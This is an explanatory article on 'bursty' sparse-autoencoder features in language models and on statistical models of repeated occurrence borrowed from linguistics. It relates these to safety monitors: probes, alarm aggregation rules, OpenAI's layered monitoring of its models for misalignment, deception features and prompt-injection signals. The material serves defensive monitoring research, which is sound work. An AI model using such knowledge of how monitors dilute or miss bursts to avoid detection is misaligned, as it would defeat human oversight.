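# Bursty features in language models and the detection of rare behaviour

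## What it means for a feature to fire, and why documents matter

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. To study what happens inside one, researchers often look for features, which are patterns in its internal numbers that appear when some concept is present, such as Arabic writing, a famous bridge, or a security flaw in code. A feature may occur in text the way a surname does, missing from most news articles but repeated twenty times in an article about someone with that name. Linguists call such words bursty. Likewise, a feature is bursty if its occurrences tend to gather in fewer documents than they would if each occurred independently of the others.

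Burstiness matters to AI safety because dangerous behaviour may also be bursty, with all of it occurring in a handful of conversations out of millions. The statistics researchers usually publish about features don't measure burstiness.

### From text to features

Before a model processes text, software splits the text into tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A thousand tokens are roughly 750 words of ordinary English. Other scripts can need more tokens for the same amount of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) analysed a small model in which a single Arabic letter could take up two tokens.

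At every token, the model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, layer by layer as it turns input words into output words. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, compares activations to neural activity in a brain, which also carries information that is hard to decode.

Most numbers in the list don't stand for a single concept. Bricken and colleagues describe one neuron (one position in the list) that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A common explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, which is a particular mixture of neurons. A feature is a direction that people interpret as standing for a concept.

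The usual tool for finding these directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a shallow network that researchers train on the activations of the model they are studying. It works in two steps. An encoder turns the activation list x at one token into one number for each candidate feature:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and the weights wᵢ and bᵢ come from training. A decoder then tries to rebuild x by adding up the feature directions dᵢ, each in proportion to its number, plus a constant list b:

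x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the size of the fᵢ. The penalty drives nearly all of them to zero, so each token has only a few active features. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and on average fewer than 300 features were active per token. One feature corresponds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations are almost all on mentions of the bridge, and weaker ones are on other San Francisco landmarks.

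None of this takes documents into account. To train their SAE, Bricken and colleagues took 250 tokens from each stretch of text and shuffled them together with tokens from other stretches, so the SAE had no information about which tokens belonged together. To see how a feature behaves across a whole conversation, researchers have to regroup the tokens afterwards. Even a short transcript can yield thousands to millions of feature activations, according to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026). The same update describes an experiment with SAEs that average the activations over a whole turn of a conversation before extracting features, which is still unusual.

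A feature fires at a token when its activation there exceeds a stated cutoff, often zero. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for Arabic script in training text that was only 0.13% Arabic. With the cutoff at zero, 81% of the tokens on which it fired were Arabic. The Arabic share was 25% among its weakest activations and 98% among activations above 5. With a higher cutoff, the feature would fire less often, and more of the tokens it fired on would be Arabic. Every rate discussed below also depends on the cutoff.

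A feature can also fire when the model isn't engaging in the behaviour the feature relates to. For example, a deception feature could presumably fire throughout a detective novel. Templeton and colleagues, who found features related to deception, warn that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things.

### Probes and monitors

Someone who already knows what to look for can skip the SAE and train a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) describes the baseline version, a logistic regression. Training fits weights to one layer's activations so that the weighted sum separates examples labelled as showing the concept from examples labelled as not showing it. An SAE needs no labels, but people have to work out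 afterwards what its features mean, whereas a probe produces a score for the one concept it was trained to detect.

Probes add little computation, because they read activations that the model has to compute anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) makes this point in a study of how to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Its findings informed the probes that Google has put into user-facing versions of its Gemini model. The main alternative to a probe is a text monitor, a second language model that checks the first one's input and output. Frequent checks by a second model add computation and delay.

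A monitor consists of a score for each token, a rule for combining scores over tokens, and a threshold for raising an alarm. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, use one of the simplest rules. A probe scores every token of a trace, the record of an agent's work, and the monitor flags the trace at the first token whose score exceeds the threshold. Kramár and colleagues compare several other rules, including the plain average over all tokens and the maximum of a running average, in which each new value is half the current token's score plus half the previous value. Choosing a rule involves a guess about bursts, since a plain average over a long document dilutes a short run of high scores and a maximum does not.

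The score can also come from an SAE feature. Anthropic's interpretability researchers find features in one worrying transcript and then use them as probes on others. Either way, there is one score per token, while the alarm unit, which is what the monitor flags and somebody reviews, is nearly always a message, a conversation or a whole task.

### Two ways to count

There are therefore two natural ways to measure how often a feature fires. The token rate is the share of tokens on which it fires. The document rate is the share of documents in which it fires at least once. A document is one unit of connected text, such as an article, a conversation or an agent's run.

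Published figures are usually token rates, called densities. Bricken and colleagues define a feature's density as the fraction of tokens on which it has a nonzero value. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) measures density over 15 million tokens. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, used 100 million tokens for the SAEs they trained themselves. They call a feature dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. A feature that fires throughout a few documents but nowhere else is not dense by this definition, because the rate is averaged over all the text.

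The token rate has two advantages. It doesn't depend on how a text is divided into documents, and researchers can compute it from shuffled tokens without tracking which document each one came from. But it cannot distinguish between the following two features.

### Features A and B

Suppose every document has 1,000 tokens, and two features, A and B, each fire on 1 token in 10,000. That rate is unremarkable. In one SAE that Bricken and colleagues examined, the main group of interpretable features fired on about 1 token in 100,000, with possibly another group at about 1 in 1,000.

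Feature A fires independently at each token with probability 1 in 10,000. The chance that a 1,000-token document contains no firings is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90.5%, so A fires in about 9.5% of documents. In most of those, it fires exactly once.

Feature B fires in only 1 document in 500, but it fires an average of 50 times in each of those documents. Over the whole collection, that makes 0.1 firings per document, the same as for A.

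| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Token rate | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Firings per million documents | about 100,000 | about 100,000 |
| Document rate | about 9.5% | 0.2% |
| Documents with a firing, per million | about 95,000 | about 2,000 |
| Average firings in such a document | about 1.05 | 50 |

The token rates are identical and the document rates differ almost fiftyfold. For documents of equal length, one equation covers both cases:

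token rate × document length = document rate × average firings per document that has any

A published token rate fixes the product on the right side of the equation, but not the individual factors. If no document contains more than one firing, the document rate reaches its maximum, which is 10% in this example. If the feature fires on all 1,000 tokens of every document in which it appears, the document rate falls to 0.01%. The same token rate is compatible with any document rate between these two, which differ by a factor of 1,000, the number of tokens in a document.

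The same arithmetic can be applied to a real feature on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. The feature is from Google's small model Gemma 2 2B and is associated with the word "density". Its page lists an activation density of 0.216% and a set of 36,864 text snippets of 128 tokens each. If the percentage refers to those snippets, the feature fired on about 10,200 tokens. Those tokens could be in as few as 80 snippets or as many as about 10,200, which is 0.2% to 28% of the total. The page doesn't list a document rate, which would narrow this range.

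A document rate means little without the document length. If documents were 10,000 tokens long, A would appear in 63% of them, even though the feature itself had not changed.

### Why safety work needs the document rate

A dangerous behaviour could easily resemble B. A model may help one user plan a cyberattack over many consecutive messages, but do nothing similar in its conversations with everyone else. A researcher who read 100 random documents from the example above would almost certainly find A, but would have an 82% chance of missing B.

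People also review whole conversations rather than single tokens. When OpenAI detects users who are planning to harm others, it routes their conversations to a small team that can ban accounts (*Helping people when they need it most*, 2025). *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes OpenAI's layered system for monitoring internal use of its models, which starts with activation probes, goes on to automated reviewers and investigators, and ends with a human response. OpenAI had earlier disclosed that it monitored tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months, and that about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts that went to staff for review, according to the trade publication SecurityBrief New Zealand. Many of those came from deliberate tests.

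The reviewers' workload depends on how many documents they have to open. If every firing raised an alarm, features A and B would each produce about 100,000 token-level alarms per million documents, but the reviewers would have to open about 95,000 documents for A and about 2,000 for B.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) measures the same rare events by user and by message, much as a feature's firing can be counted by document and by token. It estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the estimates were 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. To calculate the share of users from the share of messages, we would need to know how many messages people send and how concentrated the worrying messages are in the same accounts. OpenAI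 also cautions that because these events are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers significantly.

Four practical tasks depend on whether a feature is more like A or more like B:

- Measuring how bursty it is, with a statistic that separates the two cases.
- Estimating how often it fires, and how far to trust the estimate. Fifty firings in one document are much weaker evidence about the overall rate than fifty firings in fifty documents.
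- Setting an alarm threshold, so that a monitor catches the conversations that matter without giving reviewers more than they can read.
- Planning a sample that is large enough to have a good chance of including a behaviour that occurs in 1 conversation in 500, or in far fewer.

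## Do features in language models fire in bursts?

Many features appear to fire in bursts, at least among those common enough to measure, but the evidence is indirect. Researchers have measured how long a feature's signal lasts after it fires, and how often a feature appears in two neighbouring passages of one document. Distinguishing feature A from feature B would require counting how many times each fires per document, which neither measurement does.

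### How long a feature's signal lasts

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, studied two small models, Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. Their text came from the Pile, a public collection of English documents from 22 sources, including academic papers, web pages, books, code and online discussions. For each model they trained two standard kinds of SAE with 16,384 features, of which about 20 were active per token. Neither kind was designed to favour features that last.

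Their measure starts from the projection p = d · x, which is how strongly the model's activations x point along a feature's direction d. The projection exists at every token, whether or not the feature fires there. Luo and colleagues found the tokens where a feature fires and looked at its projection τ tokens later:

R(τ) = (average p at τ tokens after a firing − average p overall) / (average p at a firing − average p overall)

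R(τ) is 1 if the signal is as strong τ tokens after a firing as it was at the firing, and 0 if it has returned to its average level. For example, if a feature's projection averages 2 over all text, 12 where the feature fires, and 5 at 64 tokens after a firing, then R(64) is (5 − 2)/(12 − 2), or 0.3.

Some persistence would occur even in text with no overall subject, because the words within a sentence are related. As a control, the researchers made shuffled texts of this kind by joining whole sentences from different documents, never taking two in a row from the same one.

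R was measured at distances τ from 1 to 512 tokens. In natural documents, the median feature's signal was still clearly above its usual level after 512 tokens, while in shuffled text it had faded well before that. The decay roughly followed a power law, R ∝ τ^(−β), with β about 0.32 for natural documents and 0.87 to 0.92 for shuffled ones. On these fits, the signal falls about sevenfold between 1 and 512 tokens in natural text and more than 200-fold in shuffled text. Most of the long-range persistence must therefore come from the document rather than the sentence.

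Luo and colleagues also checked whether earlier firings carry information that the SAE misses later. They took the SAE's reconstruction of the activations at one token, added a weighted copy of the feature activations from an earlier token, and fitted the weights to reduce the error. On new documents, activations from one token earlier removed 0.6% to 0.9% of the remaining error in Pythia and about 0.4% in Gemma. The gain shrank with distance, and activations from shuffled text gave no gain. Between 76% and 91% of the weights were positive, so most features carried some information forward.

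The small size of these gains is only weak evidence against bursts. If a feature fires again at the later token, the reconstruction already includes its contribution, so there is little error left for its earlier firing to correct.

### Fast and slow features

The medians hide large differences between features. To measure them, Luo and colleagues built an SAE in which each feature has a memory:

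h(t) = λ h(t−1) + (1 − λ) a(t)

Here a(t) is the feature's ordinary activation at token t, and h(t) is a running state that the decoder uses to rebuild the model's activations. Training sets a separate λ between 0 and 0.999 for each feature. If remembering a feature helps reconstruct later tokens, its λ goes up.

In Pythia-160M the median λ was about 0.13 and the 95th percentile about 0.44, so there were many fast features and a small tail of slow ones. Different starting values for λ led to nearly the same distribution. Features with a higher λ also had a higher R, so the two measures broadly agree. A few examples show what kinds of feature ended up at each end:

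| What the feature responds to | Model | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmology and advanced science | Gemma 2 2B | 0.918 |
| Ethnic diversity and discrimination | Pythia-160M | 0.703 |
| Weather and climate | Pythia-160M | 0.379 |
| The phrase "U.S. Pat. No." | Pythia-160M | 0.048 |
| Terms of software licences | Gemma 2 2B | 0.001 |
| SQL commands that create tables | Pythia-160M | 0.0004 |

Larger models had slower features. The median λ rose from 0.125 in Pythia-160M to 0.338 in Pythia-12B. This may be because larger models keep track of more context. However, every SAE had 16,384 features regardless of the model's size, so the larger models' features may just have been coarser.

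λ measures how much of a feature's state carries over to the next token, and a burst can last much longer than that state if the feature keeps firing. At the median λ of 0.13, only 13% of the state carries over. Even the cosmology feature loses half of its state in about eight tokens, so it has to keep firing to stay active through an article on cosmology, which can be thousands of tokens long. Luo and colleagues suggest that both carried-over state and renewed firing helped slow features keep a signal of prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in text that an agent reads) over hundreds of tokens.

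The renewed firing is also patchy. The researchers scored how sharply a feature's activation jumps between neighbouring tokens. The raw activations of slow features scored 0.21 to 0.26, compared with 0.13 to 0.15 for features in the comparison SAEs. Slow features fired more than expected at punctuation and conjunctions, while fast features did so at nouns. So a slow feature's burst may consist of scattered firings at commas and full stops within one long passage on the same subject.

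Fast features can be bursty too. A feature for "U.S. Pat. No." needs no memory, because the SAE can detect it from the phrase alone. But patents cite other patents, sometimes dozens of them, and most other documents never use the phrase. Counted by document, this feature would probably look a lot like B.

### Why the signal persists

One reason to expect bursts is that a model's activations change slowly in some respects. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) tried to express the activations at one token as a combination of the activations at earlier tokens. The previous 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance. Part of that is due to having 500 vectors to combine. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, the width of Gemma 2 2B, 500 random directions would capture about 22% of a vector on average. Even allowing for this, the activations depend strongly on context.

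The activations were also non-stationary, meaning their statistics changed over the course of a text. Correlations between tokens depended on their position in the text, and the number of dimensions needed to describe the activations grew as the text went on.

Standard SAE training ignores all this, since its objective has no term that links two tokens. Lubana and colleagues prove that this amounts to assuming the feature activations z are independent over time:

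P(z₁, …, z_T) = P(z₁) × P(z₂) × … × P(z_T)

This assumption describes feature A. Other features don't have to behave like A, because the trained SAE still responds to whatever activations it receives, and similar activations at two tokens tend to switch on the same features. The persistence that Luo and colleagues found in standard SAEs arose despite the training objective, which makes it more plausible that the persistence comes from the model and the text.

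Standard SAEs may even understate persistence. Lubana and colleagues split activations into a slow-changing half and a fast-changing half with equal energy, then measured how similar each SAE's output was to each half on a scale from 0 to 1. Three standard SAEs scored 0.35 to 0.37 for the slow half and 0.54 for the fast half. So a slow-changing concept may be present in the model without any single feature of a standard SAE following it closely.

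In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) tried to correct this using the idea from linguistics that meaning tends to stay stable over a passage while grammar changes from word to word. In a sentence about photosynthesis, a feature for plant biology should stay active throughout, while a feature for plural nouns should fire only on words such as "plants". They reserved 20% of an SAE's features for meaning and added a training term that rewards those features for having similar activations at adjacent tokens of the same text and different activations across texts.

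In one experiment, the input joined a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, an article on *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question into one text. The most active features mostly switched at the boundaries, but some kept firing in later, unrelated passages. The researchers suggest that the model may retain earlier context. If so, a burst can continue after the passage that caused it has ended.

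This is limited evidence about features in general, because the training term rewards smoothness. The result also depends on the model. Using the jump score described above, Bhalla and colleagues found that the meaning features in Pythia-160M were smoother (0.09) than the remaining features (0.17). Luo and colleagues trained the same kind of SAE on the same model and found the reverse, with 0.18 for the meaning features and 0.11 for the rest. For Gemma 2 2B, both groups found 0.10 for the meaning features and 0.15 for the rest. When Luo and colleagues compared the two sets by R instead, they found no clear separation in either model, so training a feature to be smooth from one token to the next doesn't seem to guarantee that it lasts.

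### Comparing two chunks of one document

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a measure closer to the document rate in *Beyond Token Scale*. They cut documents into chunks of 32 to 512 tokens and recorded whether each feature fired in each chunk. Their PersistenceLift is the probability that a feature fires in both of two adjacent chunks of the same document, minus the probability that it fires in both chunks of a length-matched pair from different documents. They averaged this difference over features.

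They ran each chunk separately through Qwen3.5-9B-Base, a model with about 9 billion parameters, so the model had no access to the first chunk while it processed the second. Any extra tendency to fire in both must therefore come from what the two passages have in common and not from the model's memory of the first. Luo and colleagues can't separate these two causes in this way, because their model processed whole documents.

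Wang and colleagues compared five SAE designs on 2,048 pairs of chunks. The design with the highest lift was trained to predict the average activations of one chunk from those of its neighbour. That training target favours information shared across passages, so the ranking is better evidence of how to train a lasting feature than of how bursty ordinary features are.

The designs also count slightly different events. In an SAE that works token by token, a chunk counts if the feature fires on any token in it. The chunk-level designs average the activations before applying the cutoff, so a chunk with only a brief firing may not count.

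### Why rare features drop out of the averages

Suppose 1,000-token documents are split into two halves, and features A and B are as described earlier, with B firing in both halves of every document where it appears. Suppose also that a common feature C fires in both halves of every second document and never in the others. The following figures are calculations and not measurements:

| | A | B | C |
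|---|---|---|---|
| Fires in both halves of one document | 0.24% | 0.2% | 50% |
| Fires in both halves of a mixed pair | 0.24% | 0.0004% | 25% |
| Lift, in percentage points | 0 | 0.2 | 25 |
| Chance of firing in the second half after firing in the first | 4.9% | 100% | 100% |

B is as concentrated as C, since each fires in the second half whenever it has fired in the first. But one feature like C adds as much to the average lift as 125 features like B. A feature's lift can't exceed the share of documents in which it fires, so rare features hardly move the average, however bursty they are. The conditional chance in the last row doesn't have this problem.

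The average may leave out rare features. Wang and colleagues excluded features with support below eight, and B would appear in only about four of their 2,048 pairs, or eight chunks. Luo and colleagues kept only features that fired at least 256 times. One of their analyses used 128 documents of at most 1,024 tokens each, so the features they kept must have fired on at least 0.2% of tokens, about twenty times the rate of A or B. A sample of that size would have a 77% chance of including no document that contains B.

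Even for common features, R has another limitation, which is that it measures alignment after a firing rather than further firings. In the example where R(64) was 0.3, the average projection was 5. The feature might have fired again in 30% of cases, with a projection of 12, and returned to its usual 2 in the rest. Or the projection might have been about 5 every time, which would produce no further firings if the cutoff were 8. R is the same in both cases, although the first is a burst of firings and the second is only weak alignment that lingers after a firing.

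These studies are good evidence that common features cluster within documents. Any claim about whether, or how strongly, features for rare dangerous behaviours cluster is an extrapolation.

### Other causes of apparent bursts

A feature can look bursty for reasons that have little to do with how the model represents the concept. The most common reason is topic. A collection like the Pile contains both cancer research and computer code, so a feature for cancer registries will fire mostly in the medical papers, even if it fires quite evenly within them.

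Luo and colleagues found some direct evidence that topic plays a role. They followed exam questions on one subject with a new document on either the same subject or a different one. For each feature, they had already identified the eight others that most often fired near it. These partners were more active when the subject stayed the same, and the difference was still present up to 256 tokens into the new document. The feature itself showed a smaller difference, and randomly chosen features of similar frequency showed none. So part of the apparent persistence of features within a document comes from the persistence of its subject, which can continue into the next document.

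Topical bursts are real bursts for a monitor, because the firings do arrive together. But they depend on the mix of documents, so a feature's burstiness on the Pile may differ a lot from its burstiness on chatbot conversations, and may differ again on conversations that are all about medicine.

Repeated templates, such as those in licence notices and lists of patents, have a similar effect on a smaller scale. Bhalla and colleagues noticed features whose activation rose and fell once for each answer option in a multiple-choice question. Comparison with shuffled sentences does not rule out templates as the cause of bursts, since shuffling breaks up a repeated template as well as a subject.

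Duplicated text is a more serious problem for counting. If a paragraph appears five times in a document, a feature that fires once in the paragraph will fire five times in the document. If the whole document appears a hundred times in the collection, one document's worth of evidence will look like a hundred. Removing duplicates from the model's training data doesn't prevent this. Luo and colleagues used a Pythia model trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile, but any copies in the text they measured it on would still inflate a count.

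The SAE's sparsity rule can also distort bursts. Some SAEs keep a fixed number of features per token, so a feature is set to zero wherever enough others are stronger, even if its concept is still present. The SAEs in Luo and colleagues' study used a looser rule called BatchTopK. During training, it keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens get more features than others. After training, it instead keeps every activation above a fixed threshold.

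Lubana and colleagues prove that an SAE must switch between different sets of features, even for nearly identical activations, if it reconstructs the activations well but allows fewer active features than the activations have local dimensions. One long burst of a concept can then appear as several short bursts in different features, and each of those features may look rarer or less persistent than the concept is.

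Finally, how bursty a feature looks depends on the cutoff for counting it as firing. Weak firings are often less specific than strong ones, as with the Arabic feature described earlier, and unspecific firings are likely to be scattered over many documents. With a low cutoff, a feature with weak firings distributed like A's and strong firings distributed like B's would fire on 0.02% of tokens and in about 9.7% of documents. A cutoff that removed the weak firings would halve the token rate to 0.01% but reduce the document rate almost fifty times, to 0.2%, so the feature would look very bursty even though the model had not changed.

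So any claim about bursts needs to include the cutoff, the type of SAE and the collection of documents. It also helps to remove duplicates before counting and to repeat the count within a single topic or source.

### Features that fire almost everywhere

Bursts matter much less for dense features, which fire on more than 10% of tokens. A feature that fired independently on 10% of tokens would be absent from only about 1 in 38,000 documents of 100 tokens, so its document rate would be almost 100%. If its firings were packed as tightly as possible, it would still appear in 10% of documents. The document rate can therefore vary at most tenfold, compared with a thousandfold for a feature as rare as A in documents of 1,000 tokens. In either case, a monitor that raised an alarm whenever a dense feature fired would flag at least 10% of documents, which is too many to be useful.

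Dense features come at least partly from the model's activations, not just from a failure of SAE training. When Sun and colleagues removed the directions of the dense features from a model's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left, far fewer dense features appeared than in the original SAE. Removing the same number of non-dense features did not have this effect. Some dense features track a token's position in a sentence or paragraph, which a model presumably needs all the time, and others respond to broad classes of words such as nouns and verbs. Sun and colleagues could explain less than half of the dense features they found.

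Some of these features still fire in clusters within a document. In the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B, the researchers found dense features that fire on long runs of consecutive tokens, and their meaning seems to depend on the text. They often come in pairs that point in opposite directions. In one article, a pair separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference.

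To test this, the researchers pushed the model along one direction or the other and asked a second language model which side's examples the output resembled. For the pairs that responded best, the answer was unclear in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, but in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. Knowing that such a feature fired in a document reveals little, and the position of its runs within the document matters more.

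*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "burstiness" in a different sense. The paper introduces an autoencoder whose features are either on or off, partly to avoid dense features. It defines burstiness as log₂|h − h̄|, where h is 1 or 0 at a given token and h̄ is the feature's average. The score is high when a feature that is usually off comes on. It depends only on the feature's state at that token and its overall token rate, so A and B would get the same scores.

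## Choosing a model of repeated occurrence from the study of words

To tell feature A from feature B, a measure has to use what happens in a document after the first occurrence. Linguists have measured this for words and built statistical models that predict how many documents will contain a word once, twice or twenty times. Their evidence comes from ordinary text, much of it news, not from the internal activity of language models. Applying this evidence to features relies on an analogy, but a fairly good one, since many features respond to the same subjects that make words repeat.

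### The chance of a second mention

If a word has occurred once in a document, how likely is it to occur again? To find out, Church (2000), in *Empirical Estimates of Adaptation*, split each story from the Associated Press (AP) news agency into two equal halves. For the word "hostages" in 1990, the stories fell into four groups:

| | In the second half | Not in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| In the first half | 638 | 505 |
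| Not in the first half | 557 | 76,787 |

Of the 1,143 stories with "hostages" in the first half, 638 (56%) also had it in the second half. Of the 77,344 stories without it in the first half, only 557 (0.72%) had it in the second. Across all stories, 1.5% had the word in the second half. If the halves were independent, about 17 stories would have had the word in both, instead of 638.

The 56% is the word's adaptation, the chance that it occurs again given that it has occurred once. Church calls the 0.72% negative adaptation. This figure is below 1.5% because a first half without "hostages" is weak evidence that the story is about something else.

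The paper's most famous example is the surname of Manuel Noriega, the Panamanian leader. The chance p of a first mention was about 0.006. If mentions were independent, the chance of two would be p², or about 1 in 28,000. The actual chance was about 0.75p, or 1 in 220, which is 125 times higher.

Other words adapt much less. These are the figures for 1991:

| Word | Chance in the second half | Chance after occurring in the first | Ratio |
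|---|---|---|---|
| Noriega | 0.38% | 80% | 210 |
| hostages | 1.3% | 59% | 45 |
| Kennedy | 1.5% | 40% | 27 |
| except | 1.4% | 4.7% | 3.4 |
| John | 6.6% | 16% | 2.4 |

"Kennedy" and "except" are about equally common, but "Kennedy" is more than eight times as likely to recur. A story that mentions Kennedy is probably about a Kennedy, whereas "except" can appear in a story on any subject. Church found similar contrasts in other years of AP news, and words that adapted strongly in one year tended to do so in another.

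A word's adaptation depends surprisingly little on how common the word is. Between 1990 and 1991, the share of stories with "Aristide" in their second half rose almost sixfold, from 0.06% to 0.35%, while the word's adaptation fell only from 90% to 77%. Church found that, across the whole vocabulary, the chance of a first mention depends strongly on a word's frequency, while the chance of a second hardly depends on it.

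That result is an average. The ratios for individual rare words are unstable, so Church grouped words by how many documents contained them in one year, then computed each group's adaptation from another year. Rare words are therefore likely to recur on average, but we can infer little from this about any particular word. Likewise, an average across features would be weak evidence about a single feature that has fired in only three documents.

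The method also depends on where one divides a document. Church tried splits from 5% to 95% of the way through and found that adaptation changed by something like a factor of two, which is small compared with the differences between words. A second estimate avoids the split:

adaptation ≈ df₂ / df₁

Here df₁ is the number of documents that contain the word at least once, and df₂ is the number that contain it at least twice. The two estimates usually agree to well within a factor of two. The second estimate extends easily to third mentions (df₃ / df₂), but Church knew of no way to estimate negative adaptation with it.

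Predictions from an article's first half were badly wrong for summaries of the day's or year's news, because the second half is rarely about the same subject. They also failed where a garbled marker had merged two stories. Chat logs could easily have both problems, since users change the subject and software may join separate sessions.

A word can become more likely to appear in a story even before its first mention there, if similar stories contain it. In stories from 1991, "peace" had a 50% chance of appearing in the second half if it was in the first half. If it was missing from the first half but present in similar stories, the chance was 6.2%, and if it was missing from both, the chance was 0.9%. This resembles the finding described earlier that the features that usually occur with a given feature stay more active when the subject stays the same.

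### The Poisson baseline

Adaptation is a single number. It doesn't reveal how many documents contain a word exactly five times, or more than fifty. For that we need a distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible count k. The simplest candidate is the Poisson distribution:

P(k) = e^(−θ) θ^k / k!

The Poisson distribution has one parameter, θ, which is the average number of occurrences per document, f/D, where f is the word's total count and D is the number of documents. The distribution describes a word that has the same small chance of occurring at every position, regardless of which document it is in or whether it has already occurred. Feature A fits this description.

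Church and Gale, in *Inverse Document Frequency (IDF)*, tested the Poisson on 85,432 AP stories from 1989. They compared words with almost the same total count:

| | boycott | somewhat |
|---|---|---|
| Total occurrences | 1,009 | 1,013 |
| Stories predicted by the Poisson | 1,003 | 1,007 |
| Stories actually containing the word | 676 | 979 |
| Variance predicted by the Poisson | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| Actual variance of the count per story | 0.027 | 0.013 |

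"Somewhat" is close to the prediction, but "boycott" is not. The extra variance of "boycott" comes from stories that mention it several times. "Boycott" had the same heavy tail in all five years that Church and Gale examined, not only in 1989.

The Poisson distribution fits the counts of some words well. In *Parametric Models of Linguistic Count Data*, Jansche revisits counts that Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace made to determine who wrote the disputed essays in *The Federalist*. In 247 passages by Alexander Hamilton, the word "any" was absent from 125, occurred once in 88 and twice in 26. A Poisson distribution with the same average gives about 126, 85 and 28.

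But even words with little content of their own can deviate from a Poisson distribution. In the Brown Corpus, a collection of 500 American texts, Church found that many news and fiction texts contained "said" more than 15 times, while some scholarly texts hardly used it. A Poisson distribution with the same rate for every text can't produce such a wide spread. So a departure from the Poisson shows that the rate varies between documents, but not whether the cause is subject, genre or author.

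### Letting the rate vary between documents

The obvious remedy is to allow more than one rate. The two-Poisson model assumes that a share q of documents has a low rate θ₁ and the rest a high rate θ₂:

P(k) = q e^(−θ₁) θ₁^k / k! + (1 − q) e^(−θ₂) θ₂^k / k!

For "boycott", the high-rate documents would be those about boycotts. The model has three parameters, q, θ₁ and θ₂. *A Bayesian mixture model for term re-occurrence and burstiness* (Sarkar, Garthwaite and De Roeck, 2005) reports that the model often underestimates the chance that a word occurs exactly twice. One likely reason is that many documents are only partly about a subject, and their rates fall between θ₁ and θ₂.

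In *N-Poisson Document Modelling*, Margulis fitted mixtures of n Poisson distributions to every word in four document collections and found that over 70% of the frequent words were consistent with such a mixture. However, each additional distribution adds two parameters to estimate, its rate and its share of documents, and a rare word seldom occurs in enough documents to estimate them.

Instead of adding classes one by one, Church and Gale (1995), in *Poisson mixtures*, let θ vary continuously, with a density φ(θ) that describes how common each rate is among documents:

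P(k) = ∫ φ(θ) e^(−θ) θ^k / k! dθ

Nobody has to know why a document has the rate it has. Subject, author and genre all contribute to φ. If φ is a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves over positive numbers, the integral has an exact solution called the negative binomial. With shape r and scale s for the gamma distribution, it is:

P(k) = [Γ(r + k) / (k! Γ(r))] × s^k / (1 + s)^(r + k)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The average count is m = rs, and the variance is

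m + m²/r

The first term is the ordinary Poisson variance, and m²/r comes from the variation in rates. When r is small, most documents have a rate near zero and a few have a high one. As r grows, m²/r approaches zero and the distribution approaches a Poisson.

For "boycott", the average count of 0.0118 and variance of 0.027 imply an r of about 0.009. The negative binomial with those values predicts that about 650 stories contain the word. The actual number is 676, whereas the Poisson predicted 1,003.

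Gotoh and Renals found in *Variable Word Rate N-grams* that the negative binomial fitted most words reasonably well in 2,583 transcripts of broadcast news. "For" and "you" were about equally common overall, but 11% of transcripts had no "for" and 33% had no "you". "Church" appeared in only 93 transcripts, but occurred more than ten times in 28 of them.

Those counts are adjusted, however, because the formula has no term for document length. Gotoh and Renals scaled every transcript to 1,000 words, so a single mention in a 100-word transcript became ten. When documents differ greatly in length, this scaling could produce some of the apparent burstiness.

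The negative binomial can also go wrong when nearly all documents lack the word. Jansche shows this for "his" in 509 passages from *The Federalist*. The last column adds a separate group of passages in which the word never occurs:

| Occurrences of "his" | Passages observed | Negative binomial | With extra zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 405 | 403.9 | 405.0 |
| 1 | 39 | 48.3 | 40.2 |
| 2 | 26 | 21.7 | 24.2 |
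| 3 | 18 | 12.1 | 14.9 |
| 4 or more | 21 | 22.4 | 24.6 |

The negative binomial overshoots at one occurrence and falls short at two and three. With so much probability at zero, it has to leave a lot at one as well. Jansche's alternative is a zero-inflated model, which breaks this link:

P(k) = z + (1 − z) F(0) if k = 0, and (1 − z) F(k) if k > 0

Here z is the share of documents for which the word is off topic, and F is any ordinary count distribution. For "his", z was about 66%. This makes sense for essays on constitutional law, many of which don't discuss any individual man. *Federalist* No. 23, on the powers of the federal government, never uses the word, while No. 72, on presidential terms, uses it 35 times.

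The extra parameter makes the observed counts about seven times as probable, a modest improvement. A standard goodness-of-fit test wouldn't reject either model on these 509 passages. For a behaviour that almost never occurs, though, it could matter whether a feature can't fire in a document or could have fired but didn't.

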